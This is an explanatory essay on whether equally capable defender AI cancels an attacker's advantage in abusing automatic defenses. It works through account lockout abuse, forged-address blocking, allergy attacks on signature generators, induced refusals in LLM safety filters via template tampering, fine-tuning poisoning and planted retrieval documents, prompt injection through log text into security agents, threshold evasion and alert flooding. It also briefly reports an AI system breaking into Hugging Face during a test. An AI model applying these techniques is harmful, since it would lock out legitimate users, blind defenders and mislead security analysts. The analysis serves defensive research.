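# Whether equally capable defender AI cancels an attacker's advantage in exploiting automatic defenses

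## How can an automatic defense be turned against its owner?

Many computer security defenses act without waiting for a person. For example, a website might lock an account after five wrong passwords, or a firewall might drop all traffic from an address that has just sent something hostile. These defenses act whenever a preset condition is met, regardless of who caused it or why, so an attacker who can work out the condition can trigger the defense on purpose or stay just short of triggering it.

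Attackers could turn automatic defenses against their owners by hand more than twenty years ago. Now both sides have AI. An AI system can probe and study a target's defenses quickly and cheaply, and the usual reply is that the defender can have the same system. Under AI parity, where attacker and defender use equally capable AI, the defender could attack its own defenses first and remove any weaknesses it finds. Whether that reply holds depends a good deal on how the abuse works, and most of the abuse doesn't need AI.

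### Evidence, condition, response

A triggerable defense collects evidence, such as a record of login attempts, and checks it against a condition called the trigger, such as five failures in a row. When the condition is met, the defense carries out a response, such as locking the account. The evidence is usually the weak point, because it comes from outside and the attacker writes some of it.

In *Intrusion Detection and Network-Based Attacks*, the computer scientist Paul van Oorschot (2019) distinguishes detection systems, which report suspicious events to people, from prevention systems, which also act on those events in real time by ending a connection or killing a process. Both fit the description above. A detection system responds by raising an alarm, and its owner loses the time someone spends investigating it.

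The simplest prevention systems are look-up tables. *Intrusion Response Systems* (Foo, Glause and colleagues, 2008), a survey from Purdue University, describes a class of them in which an administrator anticipates every alert the system could raise and an expert writes down a response to each. More elaborate systems in the survey weigh the amount of evidence and the severity of the response before they act. This makes the response harder to predict, but the evidence still comes from the system's alerts.

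Defenders automate because people are slow. Before automation, according to Foo and colleagues, an administrator who received an alert had to read the logs and run commands on one machine after another to find out whether the attack was still going on and what it had damaged. Scripted attacks move from service to service much faster than that. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) extends this reasoning to AI, arguing that agents working in parallel make more attacks financially worthwhile and that defense at human scale cannot match them. The volume of alerts is another reason to automate. According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a paper on blocking long-running intrusions, a typical company's security operations center (the team that watches its alerts) may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, or about one every 36 seconds.

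There are good reasons to automate a defense, and an owner who leaves every decision to a person will lose to fast attacks. But an automatic defense responds before anyone has asked who produced the evidence it acts on.

### Inducing a harmful response

An induced response is a defensive response that an attacker triggers because the response itself does the damage. The defense only has to work as designed for the attack to succeed, so the attacker doesn't have to get past it.

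BlackICE, a firewall of the early 2000s, could be turned against its owner when automatic blocking was switched on, because it blocked the addresses from which attacks appeared to come. The sender of an internet packet fills in its source address, and for some kinds of traffic nothing verifies it. Aqua Security's *CVE-2003-1527* (2003), a copy of the public record of the flaw, lists two BlackICE products that a remote attacker could cause to block addresses by sending packets with those addresses forged as the source. If a forged address belonged to a supplier's mail server, the owner would stop receiving the supplier's mail, even though the attacker hadn't broken into anything. The record's severity score accordingly lists a partial effect on availability and none on confidentiality or data integrity.

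The same trick works on any system that feeds alarms straight into a block list. Network Computing's *A Rookie's Guide to Defensive Blocks*, a dial-up-era magazine guide, describes a hypothetical attacker who forges packets from every address owned by AOL, then a very large internet provider. An organization with automatic blocking would cut off all AOL users. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to forge anything. Many people can share one public address, so one attacker inside a company can get the whole company blocked.

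Exploiting account lockout takes even less skill. *Inducing Account Lockout*, an entry in MITRE's public catalog of attack patterns, rates the likelihood of attack as high and the skill required as low, with no programming needed. In its example, eBay displayed the user name of an auction's highest bidder. In the final minutes, a rival could try to log in under that name three times with wrong passwords, which temporarily locked the account, and then place a bid that the victim couldn't answer. MITRE calls the example famous but gives no date and doesn't name a victim, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of a specific incident.

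In bulk the attack is very cheap. Take a site that locks an account after five wrong passwords, and an attacker with a list of 10,000 user names:

- Locking every account takes 5 × 10,000 = 50,000 login requests.
- At 500 requests a second, that is 100 seconds of traffic.
- If each lock lasts 30 minutes, repeating the 50,000 requests every half hour keeps everyone out, at an average of about 28 requests a second.
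- If users must instead phone a help desk, and each call takes five minutes, those first 100 seconds cost the owner about 833 hours of staff time.

The attacker never needs a correct password. The calculation assumes that the site counts failed logins by account and does not limit requests from a single sender. Adding such a limit makes the attack harder but has some drawbacks for the site.

A defense that writes itself a harmful rule and keeps it is worse than a lock that expires. In the 2000s, researchers were building systems to stop worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) without waiting for a human analyst. Such a system gathered suspicious traffic, extracted a pattern the samples shared, called a signature, and sent it to a filter at the edge of the network. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed how an attacker could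 use the signature generator to block ordinary traffic. The attacker sends traffic that looks suspicious but has features of ordinary traffic, so the generator produces a signature that matches ordinary traffic and the filter discards it. Chung and Mok called this an allergy attack. Other researchers had suggested comparing each new signature with a store of known normal traffic, but a follow-up paper by Chung and Mok presented two more advanced versions of the attack that this check does not stop.

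With language models the response is often a refusal. Companies place safety filters around these models, and most research on attacking the filters concerns jailbreaks, inputs that slip harmful requests through. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for the opposite error, harmless requests that the filter blocks. Their setup is easy to state. A filter f returns 1 for an unsafe request and 0 for a safe one. Each request joins the user's own text u to a template t that the user's software adds. The attacker wants an altered template t′ such that, for every harmless u,

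f(u + t) = 0 but f(u + t′) = 1.

An automated search with access to the internal parameters of Llama Guard 3, a filter built on Meta's Llama model, found harmless-looking additions of about 30 characters that made the filter reject over 97% of users' requests. In a separate attack, Zhang and colleagues added 20 doctored examples to the fine-tuning data of a ChatGPT model, which then refused 78% of requests.

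Those numbers are high, but both attacks require the attacker to be able to change the template on the user's machine or the training data. Someone with that much access could crash the software instead. Zhang and colleagues answer that induced refusals are stealthier, which is fair, since a user who sees a refusal will probably blame the filter. The filters they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current filters.

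*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack on the many AI services that look up documents and give them to the model with the user's question. An attacker who can plant a document in the collection a service searches can write it so that the model focuses on harmful text in it instead of the question. This triggers the model's guardrails, and it refuses to answer. Harmful text alone may not be enough, because the model may ignore it and answer from the other documents. However, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text among the retrieved documents causes refusals of harmless questions. The effect depends on the text's density and arrangement and on how the developer trained the model. So to succeed, the attacker must know which model the service uses or be able to test it.

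### Staying below the threshold

An attacker who wants to get in can stay under the lockout limit. Four wrong guesses on an account don't trigger a lock, so the attacker can make four guesses on each of 10,000 accounts, 40,000 in total, without locking any of them.

Changing the lockout threshold doesn't solve the problem. Locking accounts after three failures reduces the mass lockout above to only 30,000 requests, while locking them after ten gives an intruder nine guesses per account without triggering a lockout. Detection systems have a more general version of this problem. Van Oorschot explains that some intruder behavior looks like legitimate use, so an owner who broadens what counts as normal to reduce false alarms also lets more intruders through without an alarm.

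Some monitors learn a profile of normal activity, rather than using a fixed threshold, and raise an alarm when activity departs from that profile. Because people's habits change, designers may let the profile adjust itself. An intruder could then work malicious behavior into the baseline a little at a time, which van Oorschot calls session creep. Suppose a monitor flags any week in which a user downloads over 20% more than in the week before. An intruder who adds 10% a week never sets it off, even though the downloads reach almost eleven times their starting volume after 25 weeks (1.1 to the power of 25 is about 10.8). An intruder who guessed the margin wrong and added 25% would raise an alarm in the first week. Van Oorschot presents session creep as something intruders might do and cites no incident.

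Intruders can also avoid looking unusual by using only the legitimate commands already on the victim's system, a technique called living off the land. *Cutting the Fuse* points out that tools which rank alerts by statistical measures, such as how often an event occurs, handle these attacks badly because the intruder resembles a normal user by those measures. The tool may still raise an alert but rank it so low that nobody reads it.

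### Flooding the owner until the alarms stop working

An alarm is useful only while somebody acts on it. The quantity to watch is alarm precision, the share of alarms that are real:

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

Real intrusions are rare, and that alone keeps precision low. Van Oorschot shows why with a medical analogy that also applies to intrusions. If one event in 100,000 is an intrusion and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent events, 100,000 events yield about one true alarm and 1,000 false ones. About 99.9% of the alarms are false, even though no attacker has tried to trigger false alarms. He warns that staff can learn to ignore alarms altogether even when only half are false.

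According to *Cutting the Fuse*, a typical operations center receives 17,000 alerts a week, over 51% of which count as false. An attacker who causes another 17,000 false alerts that week cuts the share of true ones from just under a half to just under a quarter. Each false alert also uses resources, whether or not anyone reads it. In one early system that Foo and colleagues surveyed, the defense added 30% overhead to a web server's function call, and 80% when it also emailed the administrator.

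Overloaded analysts react in predictable ways. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists blanket rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, and too much trust in the tool's own severity scores. With a blanket suppression rule, the owner switches off part of the defense, and an attacker who learns which part can exploit the gap until someone reviews the rule.

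There is less evidence that attackers cause this fatigue on purpose than that it occurs. In an opinion piece, Govind Rammurthy, chief executive of the security company eScan, described how an attacker might do it. The attacker triggers hundreds of false alerts over days and weeks, using logins from odd places and file transfers that resemble ransomware. Staff investigate, find nothing, and eventually stop responding, and then the attacker carries out the real theft. The detector works correctly throughout, since the patterns it reports really are suspicious. But Rammurthy names no actual case, and his company sells security products.

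### Misleading the AI agent that responds

One way to handle 17,000 alerts a week is to have a language model read them, and some systems also let the model act on what it reads. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can block addresses, kill processes and quarantine files on working machines. In a factory or a power network, a mistaken action could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller.

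Here too, the weakness is the evidence, because a log includes text that outsiders choose freely, such as the body of a web request. A conventional rule only matches that text against a pattern, but text that reads like an instruction may change what a language model does next. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on AI agents that investigate break-ins to cloud services, argues that designers should assume from the start that the attacker writes part of the log. For example, a cloud provider that correctly records the names of stored files also passes on any message an attacker has put in a name. The agent may then repeat the attacker's version of events in its report or run tools outside its assigned investigation. It may also give a human analyst invented signs of an intrusion, which the analyst believes because the agent's other reports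 have been sound.

Koutidis and colleagues measured how well a model spots such text. They hid 200 hostile prompts in realistic log entries and asked a mid-sized open model (14 billion parameters) to flag them. It caught 50. Adding a standard set of guardrails raised the count to 189, with one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary log lines, but the median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. That delay takes away some of the speed that automation is meant to provide. They recommend running the system with a human in the loop or with a delay. The results are limited because the test ran on a single desktop-class machine and measured whether the model recognized hostile text, not whether it would have obeyed it.

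They also restrict what the agent can do. It picks from six kinds of action and supplies a target, and ordinary software checks the target and builds the command. This stops an attacker from inserting their own commands, but they say the choice of action and target is still open to attack. The check they describe for a network address tests its format, so a customer's address would pass just as an attacker's would. If someone persuades the agent to block a customer, they are exploiting the same flaw as in BlackICE, except that a language model now decides what to block.

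An attacker can get into a system through a defensive agent even when the agent only inspects things. *Double Agents* (AI Now Institute, July 2026) presented "Friendly Fire", a proof of concept in which agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI could end up running an attacker's code on the user's machine when asked to check untrusted code for security problems. The AI Now Institute considers human approval a weak safeguard because people who must approve a stream of requests under time pressure get tired and stop examining them.

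### What better prediction is worth to the attacker

Setting off defenses blindly mostly wastes effort. To profit, an attacker has to model the defense, which means predicting what will trigger it, what it will then do, and what that will cost its owner. A rough formula shows how the predictions combine. Let p be the chance that the attacker's input meets the condition, q the chance that the defense then responds as expected, L the owner's loss from that response (taken here as the attacker's gain) and c the cost of trying. The expected gain is

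p × q × L − c.

The attacker collects a quarter of L on average, before costs, when p and q are both 0.5, and 81% when both are 0.9. Knowing L instead tells the attacker where and when to strike. Locking out an eBay bidder is worth almost nothing three days before the auction closes but may be worth the whole auction two minutes before. An intruder who wants to stay below a threshold mainly needs to know the condition precisely, as the 10% and 25% downloads show.

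AI should make it easier for an attacker to predict each part of an automatic defense, though the evidence is strongest for predicting what triggers it. Zhang and colleagues ran a fully automatic search against Llama Guard 3. The idea predates today's language models. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) warned that an adversary could learn where a classifier goes wrong, then overwhelm it with false positives while making the real threats harder to detect. If the defender has built on a public model, the adversary can download the same model and study it in private.

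Attackers can often predict the response easily without AI. A look-up table gives the same response every time, and MITRE notes that an attacker can learn a site's lockout behavior by reading its documentation or testing their own account. An AI agent mainly lets the attacker do this reading and testing for thousands of sites at once.

The loss is the hardest thing for an outsider to learn because it depends on the owner's business. Foo and colleagues suggest that an online shop should judge an automatic response partly by the net value of the transactions that fail during an attack. An attacker wants the same figure but has no access to the shop's accounts. A language model could estimate it from sale dates, status pages and news reports, and the estimate only needs to be accurate enough to rank one target or hour above another. This ability is inferred from what such models do with other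 public documents, and there is less evidence for it than for the automated search for triggers.

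## Why might equally capable defender AI cancel the advantage?

Abusing an automatic defense benefits an attacker only if they can predict its response, and a defender with equally capable AI can make the same predictions first. The defender starts with more information because it can read its own lockout rule, while an outsider has to infer it. The defender can try 10,000 provocations on a private copy of its system, while an attacker who tries them on the live system leaves 10,000 log entries. Each discovery also helps the defender more. A software maker that corrects a bad default setting protects every customer against every attacker, including attackers who had already found the problem.

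If the owner has made the response nearly harmless, even a perfect model of the defense helps the attacker little. L in the formula for the attacker's expected gain is then near zero, and the attacker loses the resources spent on trying.

Most people who argue this way have software flaws in mind. For triggers, the argument needs five premises:

1. The defender knows its own triggers at least as well as the attacker does.
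2. The defender's search finds the abuses that the attacker's search would find, and finds them sooner.
3. The defender can repair what it finds.
4. Nothing except skill at modeling the defense favors the attacker.
5. The defender may use its AI as freely as the attacker does.

An attacker and a defender with the same model may still have different information, look in different places and act at different speeds, and one may have to obey rules that the other ignores.

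### Copying the attacker's strategy

The most general version of the argument comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It is called the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof in game theory about two-player games in which an extra move can never hurt. Suppose the second player of such a game had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof works even if nobody knows how to play the game well.

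Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to people competing with an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of influence. This influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it.

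The assumption supports an earlier argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%, divided into 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI can do, the AI should end up with no more than any one group, and people should keep about 99%. The argument relies on the symmetry between the AI and the groups, so it doesn't require anyone to know which strategy is best.

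That makes the idea attractive in security, because the owner of an alarm system doesn't need to know how an AI would abuse it if the owner's own AI is just as good at finding abuses. But the symmetry is looser here than in Christiano's easiest case, making money, where an aligned AI can copy a strategy exactly and send the proceeds to a different account. A defender gains nothing by copying a mass lockout, so it can only copy the search that found the lockout. It must then turn the result into a repair, which the attacker doesn't have to do.

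Christiano offered the assumption as a plausible default and listed eleven ways it could fail. The most important, in his view, is that alignment may be hard. People who can build capable AI but can't get it to do what they want can't use it to copy the strategy. Other failures could come from differences that equal intelligence wouldn't remove. People are physically fragile, so threats against them may work better than threats against software. An unaligned AI may accept risks of catastrophe that people would refuse, and several such AIs may find it easier to act together than people do. In the comments, Christiano added that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

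Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, objected that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI that defers to them will follow their mistaken judgments. Christiano replied that such an AI would follow the user's broad wishes, such as gaining influence and staying in control of it, rather than their hunches about which business to start. Wei Dai also found the word "assumption" misleading, because the real proposal was to work on making the assumption true. Christiano had meant something one could assume for the sake of argument, but he agreed that the research goal needed a better name. Wei Dai's reading is more useful for security, because whether a defender can match an attacker depends partly on what it has built beforehand, such as a realistic copy of its system, and on whether anyone has time to make the repairs.

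### When both sides search harder

Symmetry suggests only that neither side should pull ahead. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) make the stronger claim that when both sides invest more, the attacker tends to gain at first and the defender later. They compare this to building a wall along a border. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much.

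Their model for computer security counts zero-days, which are flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A system contains N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, each unit of effort finds one flaw, and the two sides search at random and independently. The expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. For a system with ten flaws and two sides that search equally hard, the formula gives:

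| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

A better tool helps the attacker if it takes both sides from two flaws to five, but helps the defender if it takes them from five to nine. So who gains when both sides have the same AI depends on the defender's coverage (the share of the flaws it has found) before and after the improvement. Higher coverage also increases the attacker's workload. To expect one zero-day, the attacker must find two of the ten flaws if the defender has found five, but all ten if the defender has found nine. When both sides have found nine, the table still shows an average of 0.9 zero-days, and one may be all an attacker needs, which is the point of a more pessimistic model by the security engineer Ross Anderson.

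If attackers and defenders use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show favors the defender. If both tools find the same flaws in the same order, an attacker who searches no harder than the defender finds no flaw that the defender hasn't also found. For this reason they call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, even though their basic model favors attack at first. The model also leaves out new flaws. They write that defense would win decisively if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

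*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses, points out that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in security. If they invest nothing, D is zero in the formula and the attacker keeps every flaw found.

Triggers may not follow this curve. It bends downward because the defender can eventually cover every weak point, and because covering a weak point stops the attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the first condition holds for a warship defending itself against missiles, since the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors and each interceptor may miss. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and 90% of the interceptors hit, an average of one missile in 10 gets through. When both sides scale up tenfold, to 100 missiles and 100 interceptors, the average number of hits on the ship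 also rises tenfold, from one to ten.

They don't discuss automatic defenses, but a flood of false alerts resembles the missiles more than the flaws. If an AI screener mistakenly passes 1% of false alerts to staff, ten times as many false alerts waste ten times as much staff time. Running more copies of the screener doesn't help unless the screening also gets more accurate. An owner may also know that five wrong passwords lock an account, but knowing this doesn't by itself stop an attacker from locking accounts on purpose.

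### What Mozilla found in Firefox

The optimists' best evidence comes from Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser over two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of them high in severity, almost a fifth as many as the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Firefox 148 included fixes for the 22. Mozilla then evaluated Firefox with an early version of a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found in that first evaluation.

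In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's engineers credit the increase from 22 to 271 bugs to better models and their own improved harness, the software that lets a model write test cases, run them and drop ideas that don't work. The increase therefore doesn't measure the difference between the two models alone. Mozilla built the harness after receiving Anthropic's first reports, and the harness found many more flaws even with the older model. The engineers rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the bug. Mozilla generally doesn't build a working attack to check whether a bug is exploitable, and an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to take over the browser.

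Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote the announcement, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* (2026). He says that fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, had covered some of the code well and some of it badly. Experts reading the code could find what fuzzing missed, but they were few and slow. An attacker could spend months of expert time on a single flaw, because one was enough to be useful. Mozilla couldn't do that for every flaw, so it aimed to make attacks too expensive for most attackers and accepted that it would never eliminate them. Once machines can find whatever an expert can, Holley argues, all discoveries become cheap and the attacker's long-term advantage erodes.

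AI that makes flaws faster to find can help the defender even when the attacker has it too. In a hypothetical program with 100 flaws that only experts can find, each flaw might take three months of work. The attacker needs only one flaw, which takes three months, while the defender needs all of them, which takes 25 years. If AI cuts the work to an hour per flaw, the attacker needs one hour and the defender needs 100. The defender still has to do 100 times as much work, but can now realistically finish it.

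This works only if the number of flaws is finite, which Holley says it is. Mozilla had found no category of flaw that humans can find but the model can't, and no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. He expects this to continue because people designed software like Firefox in modules so that others could reason about it. In a footnote, he adds that if AI writes more of the code and it grows beyond human comprehension, flaws may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

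It is hard to say how close Mozilla has come to finding every vulnerability in Firefox. In *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, Skye Jacobs quotes Holley telling *Wired* that, as far as Mozilla could tell, automated techniques could now cover "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs". In May Mozilla's engineers wrote that they hadn't yet found all the latent bugs. In November OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified another 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April, and the count is OpenAI's own. But by then Mozilla had been scanning Firefox with leading models for about nine months. These reports give the number of flaws found and not the total, so nobody can tell from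 them whether Firefox is in the row for five or the row for nine in Garfinkel and Dafoe's table.

A design change can remove a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has found yet. Outside researchers had several times escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier around the process that displays a web page, by tampering with the shared templates from which the browser's privileged code builds its objects. Mozilla stopped fixing these escapes one at a time and froze the templates by default. When its engineers read the logs from the AI's harness, they saw that the AI had tried this route many times and failed every time.

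### Patches, head starts and money

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

This condition has proved hard to meet. An attacker can see from a patch which lines of code were wrong, and anyone who hasn't updated is still running those lines. Attackers have worked backward from patches for decades, but it used to take skill and speed. At the end of October 2026, the Russian trade press reported that Mozilla had seen signs that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, could use the fixes to exploit some of the bugs that stronger models had found. According to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), Mozilla has halved Firefox's release cycle to one week. It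 also keeps its regression tests secret until the patch is out, because a test for a bug can reveal how the bug works.

Mozilla plans to go further and stagger its fixes, though it has set no date for this. An attacker usually needs one bug to run code inside the sandbox and another to get out of it. If Mozilla publishes fixes for the two layers at different times, a patch reveals only one of the bugs, and the attacker has to find the other unaided. The plan is sensible, but it also means that finding and fixing a flaw can briefly make users who haven't updated less safe.

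Mozilla also had a head start over attackers, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected organizations and didn't release it to the public. Antipov reports Mozilla's view that this early access let it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. A defender who gets the model on the same day as the attacker has no such lead. Even with a limited release, the lead can be short. Help Net Security cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

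Defenders also need enough people to make the fixes. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's. Jacobs reports that executives at large technology companies told Holley they expected to move thousands of engineers onto similar work for months. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that the internet runs on, and Holley warned that many of them have neither access to the models nor the time to act on a flood of reports. Firefox is therefore good evidence of what a well-staffed defender can do with a head start, but weaker evidence about a defender who merely has the same AI as the attacker.

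### Attack first, defense later

Several optimists accept these problems but expect AI to favor attackers only for a while, and defenders after that. One reason is Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. Another, from the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer (2026) in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, is that defenders adopt new tools late. He argues that security departments have become bureaucratic and spend their effort on compliance, so attackers who adopt AI sooner will find plenty of easy targets, especially among small and medium-sized businesses. As more defenders catch up, the advantage should shift to them, because AI is good at the pattern recognition that detection requires and bad at the deception and creativity that serious attacks require.

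His main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI system got in during a test and carried out 17,600 actions in four days. That was much faster than any human team could work, but the activity was also conspicuous, and Hugging Face's own AI agents detected it almost at once.

Maschmeyer's argument supports the optimists better on intrusions than on attacks that deliberately trigger a defense. Faster and more sensitive detection would help his defender against a thief, who wants to avoid notice, but it could also make a malicious lockout easier to cause, since an attacker who wants to induce a response may want to be detected. He does recognize that AI agents on either side are easy to deceive, and recommends that defenders exploit this weakness in attackers' agents and test their own for it.

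Others are less willing to forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that defensive AI can shift the balance between attack and defense unpredictably, because attackers can also use tools that find software flaws. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is very useful to ask which side the balance favors, since the aim is to push it toward defense either way. The forecast that AI will favor attackers first and defenders later also has no dates attached. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't say when defenders will reach the favorable part of the curve, and Maschmeyer writes that a golden age of defense won't arrive by itself.

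### From code flaws to triggers

Nearly all of this concerns mistakes in code. A trigger is usually intentional, since the owner wants accounts to lock when someone is guessing passwords. The owner needs to find a way of triggering the lock that does more harm than the lock prevents. Mozilla's method can still apply, because a defender can replay many provocations against a copy of its own system and measure what happens.

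The owner of a website that locks an account after five wrong passwords can copy the login system onto isolated machines and fill it with 10,000 invented users who log in at ordinary times. An AI agent with a list of user names but no passwords then tries to cause as much trouble as it can. It might start with five wrong guesses on every account. The owner counts how many invented users can't get in over the next hour and how many requests the agent needed. The agent then tries fewer guesses, different senders, forged addresses, or sending requests slowly instead of in a burst. The owner ranks the results by harm per request, changes the rule and replays everything. The replay must include some genuine password-guessing attacks, because otherwise a rule that never locks anyone out would get a perfect score.

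Mozilla already works in much this way with code. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) describes isolated virtual machines that each run their own copy of Firefox and are destroyed after the analysis. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, told the outlet that the system filters out false positives extremely reliably "so long as you have a clearly defined success condition". For memory errors, the agent has to keep working until a standard tool called Address Sanitizer reports an error. Mozilla had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total.

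Some triggers have an equally simple test for success. The provocation has worked if a user with the right password can't log in, or if a supplier's mail stops arriving. An intruder who stays below a threshold is also easy to score, because the simulated theft either raises an alarm or doesn't, and a copy can run through 25 weeks of slowly growing downloads in an afternoon. Exhausting the staff is much harder to test this way, because the damage happens when tired people stop reading alerts, and a virtual machine doesn't reproduce their fatigue. The owner could assume that analysts give up after a certain number of false alarms, but the result would then depend on that assumption.

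Mozilla's posts and the press accounts of them report no such test on triggers. Maschmeyer urges defenders to test their own agents against deception but gives no results from such a test. Zhang, Xiong and Mao came close by automating a search for ways to make Llama Guard 3 refuse harmless requests, but they took the attacker's role. A company that runs the filter already has the inside access the search needs, and could do the search before anyone else does.

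## Does the defender know its triggers better than an attacker can learn them?

A company that runs an automatic defense has the rule that triggers it, logs of every time it acted, a map of the machines behind it, and a fair idea of what an hour's outage would cost. An outsider has to guess at all of this, and the company can change much of it overnight.

The difference remains when both sides use the same AI. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3, told reporters in October that leading models learn from public material such as vulnerability reports. He said this material is less useful than an organization's internal data, such as its network configuration (The Straits Times, *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*). A defender can give its model that data, while an attacker has to steal it or work it out.

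But an owner can have all the settings and still not understand the defense. An attacker with a copy of a security product can take it apart more thoroughly than an ordinary customer would. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) did this in *Rouxii* with three open-source honeypots, decoy machines that attract intruders and record what they do. They found a way to freeze Conpot, a honeypot that imitates industrial controllers, while routine checks still reported it as reachable. Conpot's own log recorded nothing, so an owner relying on it would have known less about the defense than the attacker.

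The attacker has several ways to catch up. Vendors publish manuals that list the default settings, and an attacker who buys a copy of the product can study how it behaves. A stolen configuration file is more useful because it holds the owner's own thresholds, exceptions and address lists, though it goes out of date when the owner changes them. An attacker without any files can still provoke the defense and watch how it responds. Attackers also lose files of their own. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which Palo Alto Networks investigators identified the attacker's AI model from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had accidentally left exposed.

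### What a visible response gives away

An attacker who tests a lockout on their own account looks like a forgetful customer and learns the limit as soon as the account locks. They also learn from failures that don't trigger the lock, because four of them in a row rule out every limit below five.

Some thresholds take more than one attempt to find. Suppose a storage service suspends any account whose weekly downloads grow by more than a set percentage. The limit could be any whole number from 1 to 100. The attacker opens an account and increases its downloads by 50%. If the service suspends the account, the limit is below 50; if not, it is 50 or more. Each test roughly halves the possibilities, so seven tests are enough (2 to the power of 7 is 128). At one test a week, the search takes seven weeks, but an attacker with 99 accounts growing at different rates can finish it in one week.

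In general, an attacker who sees only whether a defense responded learns at most one bit per probe, and needs about log₂ N well-chosen probes to find one setting among N. Most thresholds have so few sensible values that the limit offers little protection.

The owner can make the search harder by hiding or delaying the response. An alarm that only reaches staff reveals little to the attacker until staff act on it, but a lockout can't be hidden from the person locked out. The owner can also keep changing the setting. *WiP* (Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues, 2024), a plan for research on layered deception, compares frequent changes to a system with a casino dealer shuffling the cards to defeat card counting, because whatever the attacker has learned becomes obsolete. A monthly change would spoil the seven-week search above, but not the one-week search. The one-week search is riskier for the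 attacker, though, because 99 new accounts growing at 99 different rates would themselves look suspicious.

An attacker with many AI agents can lose one per probe and still continue. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), groups of small AI agents attacked a mock data service containing a planted key. In one run, the service cut off three of five attacking agents when they used the key, 39 to 59 seconds after they had received it, while the other two kept their access. Cutting off only the agent responsible protects innocent users, but it also leaves the attacker with agents that could learn from the loss. The agents in this run didn't learn much. The three that were cut off kept sending requests, 58 in all, and some tried the same key again minutes later.

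### Products that many owners share

An attacker who buys the same product can experiment on it without touching the target's live system, and the experiments are then logged on the attacker's own machine.

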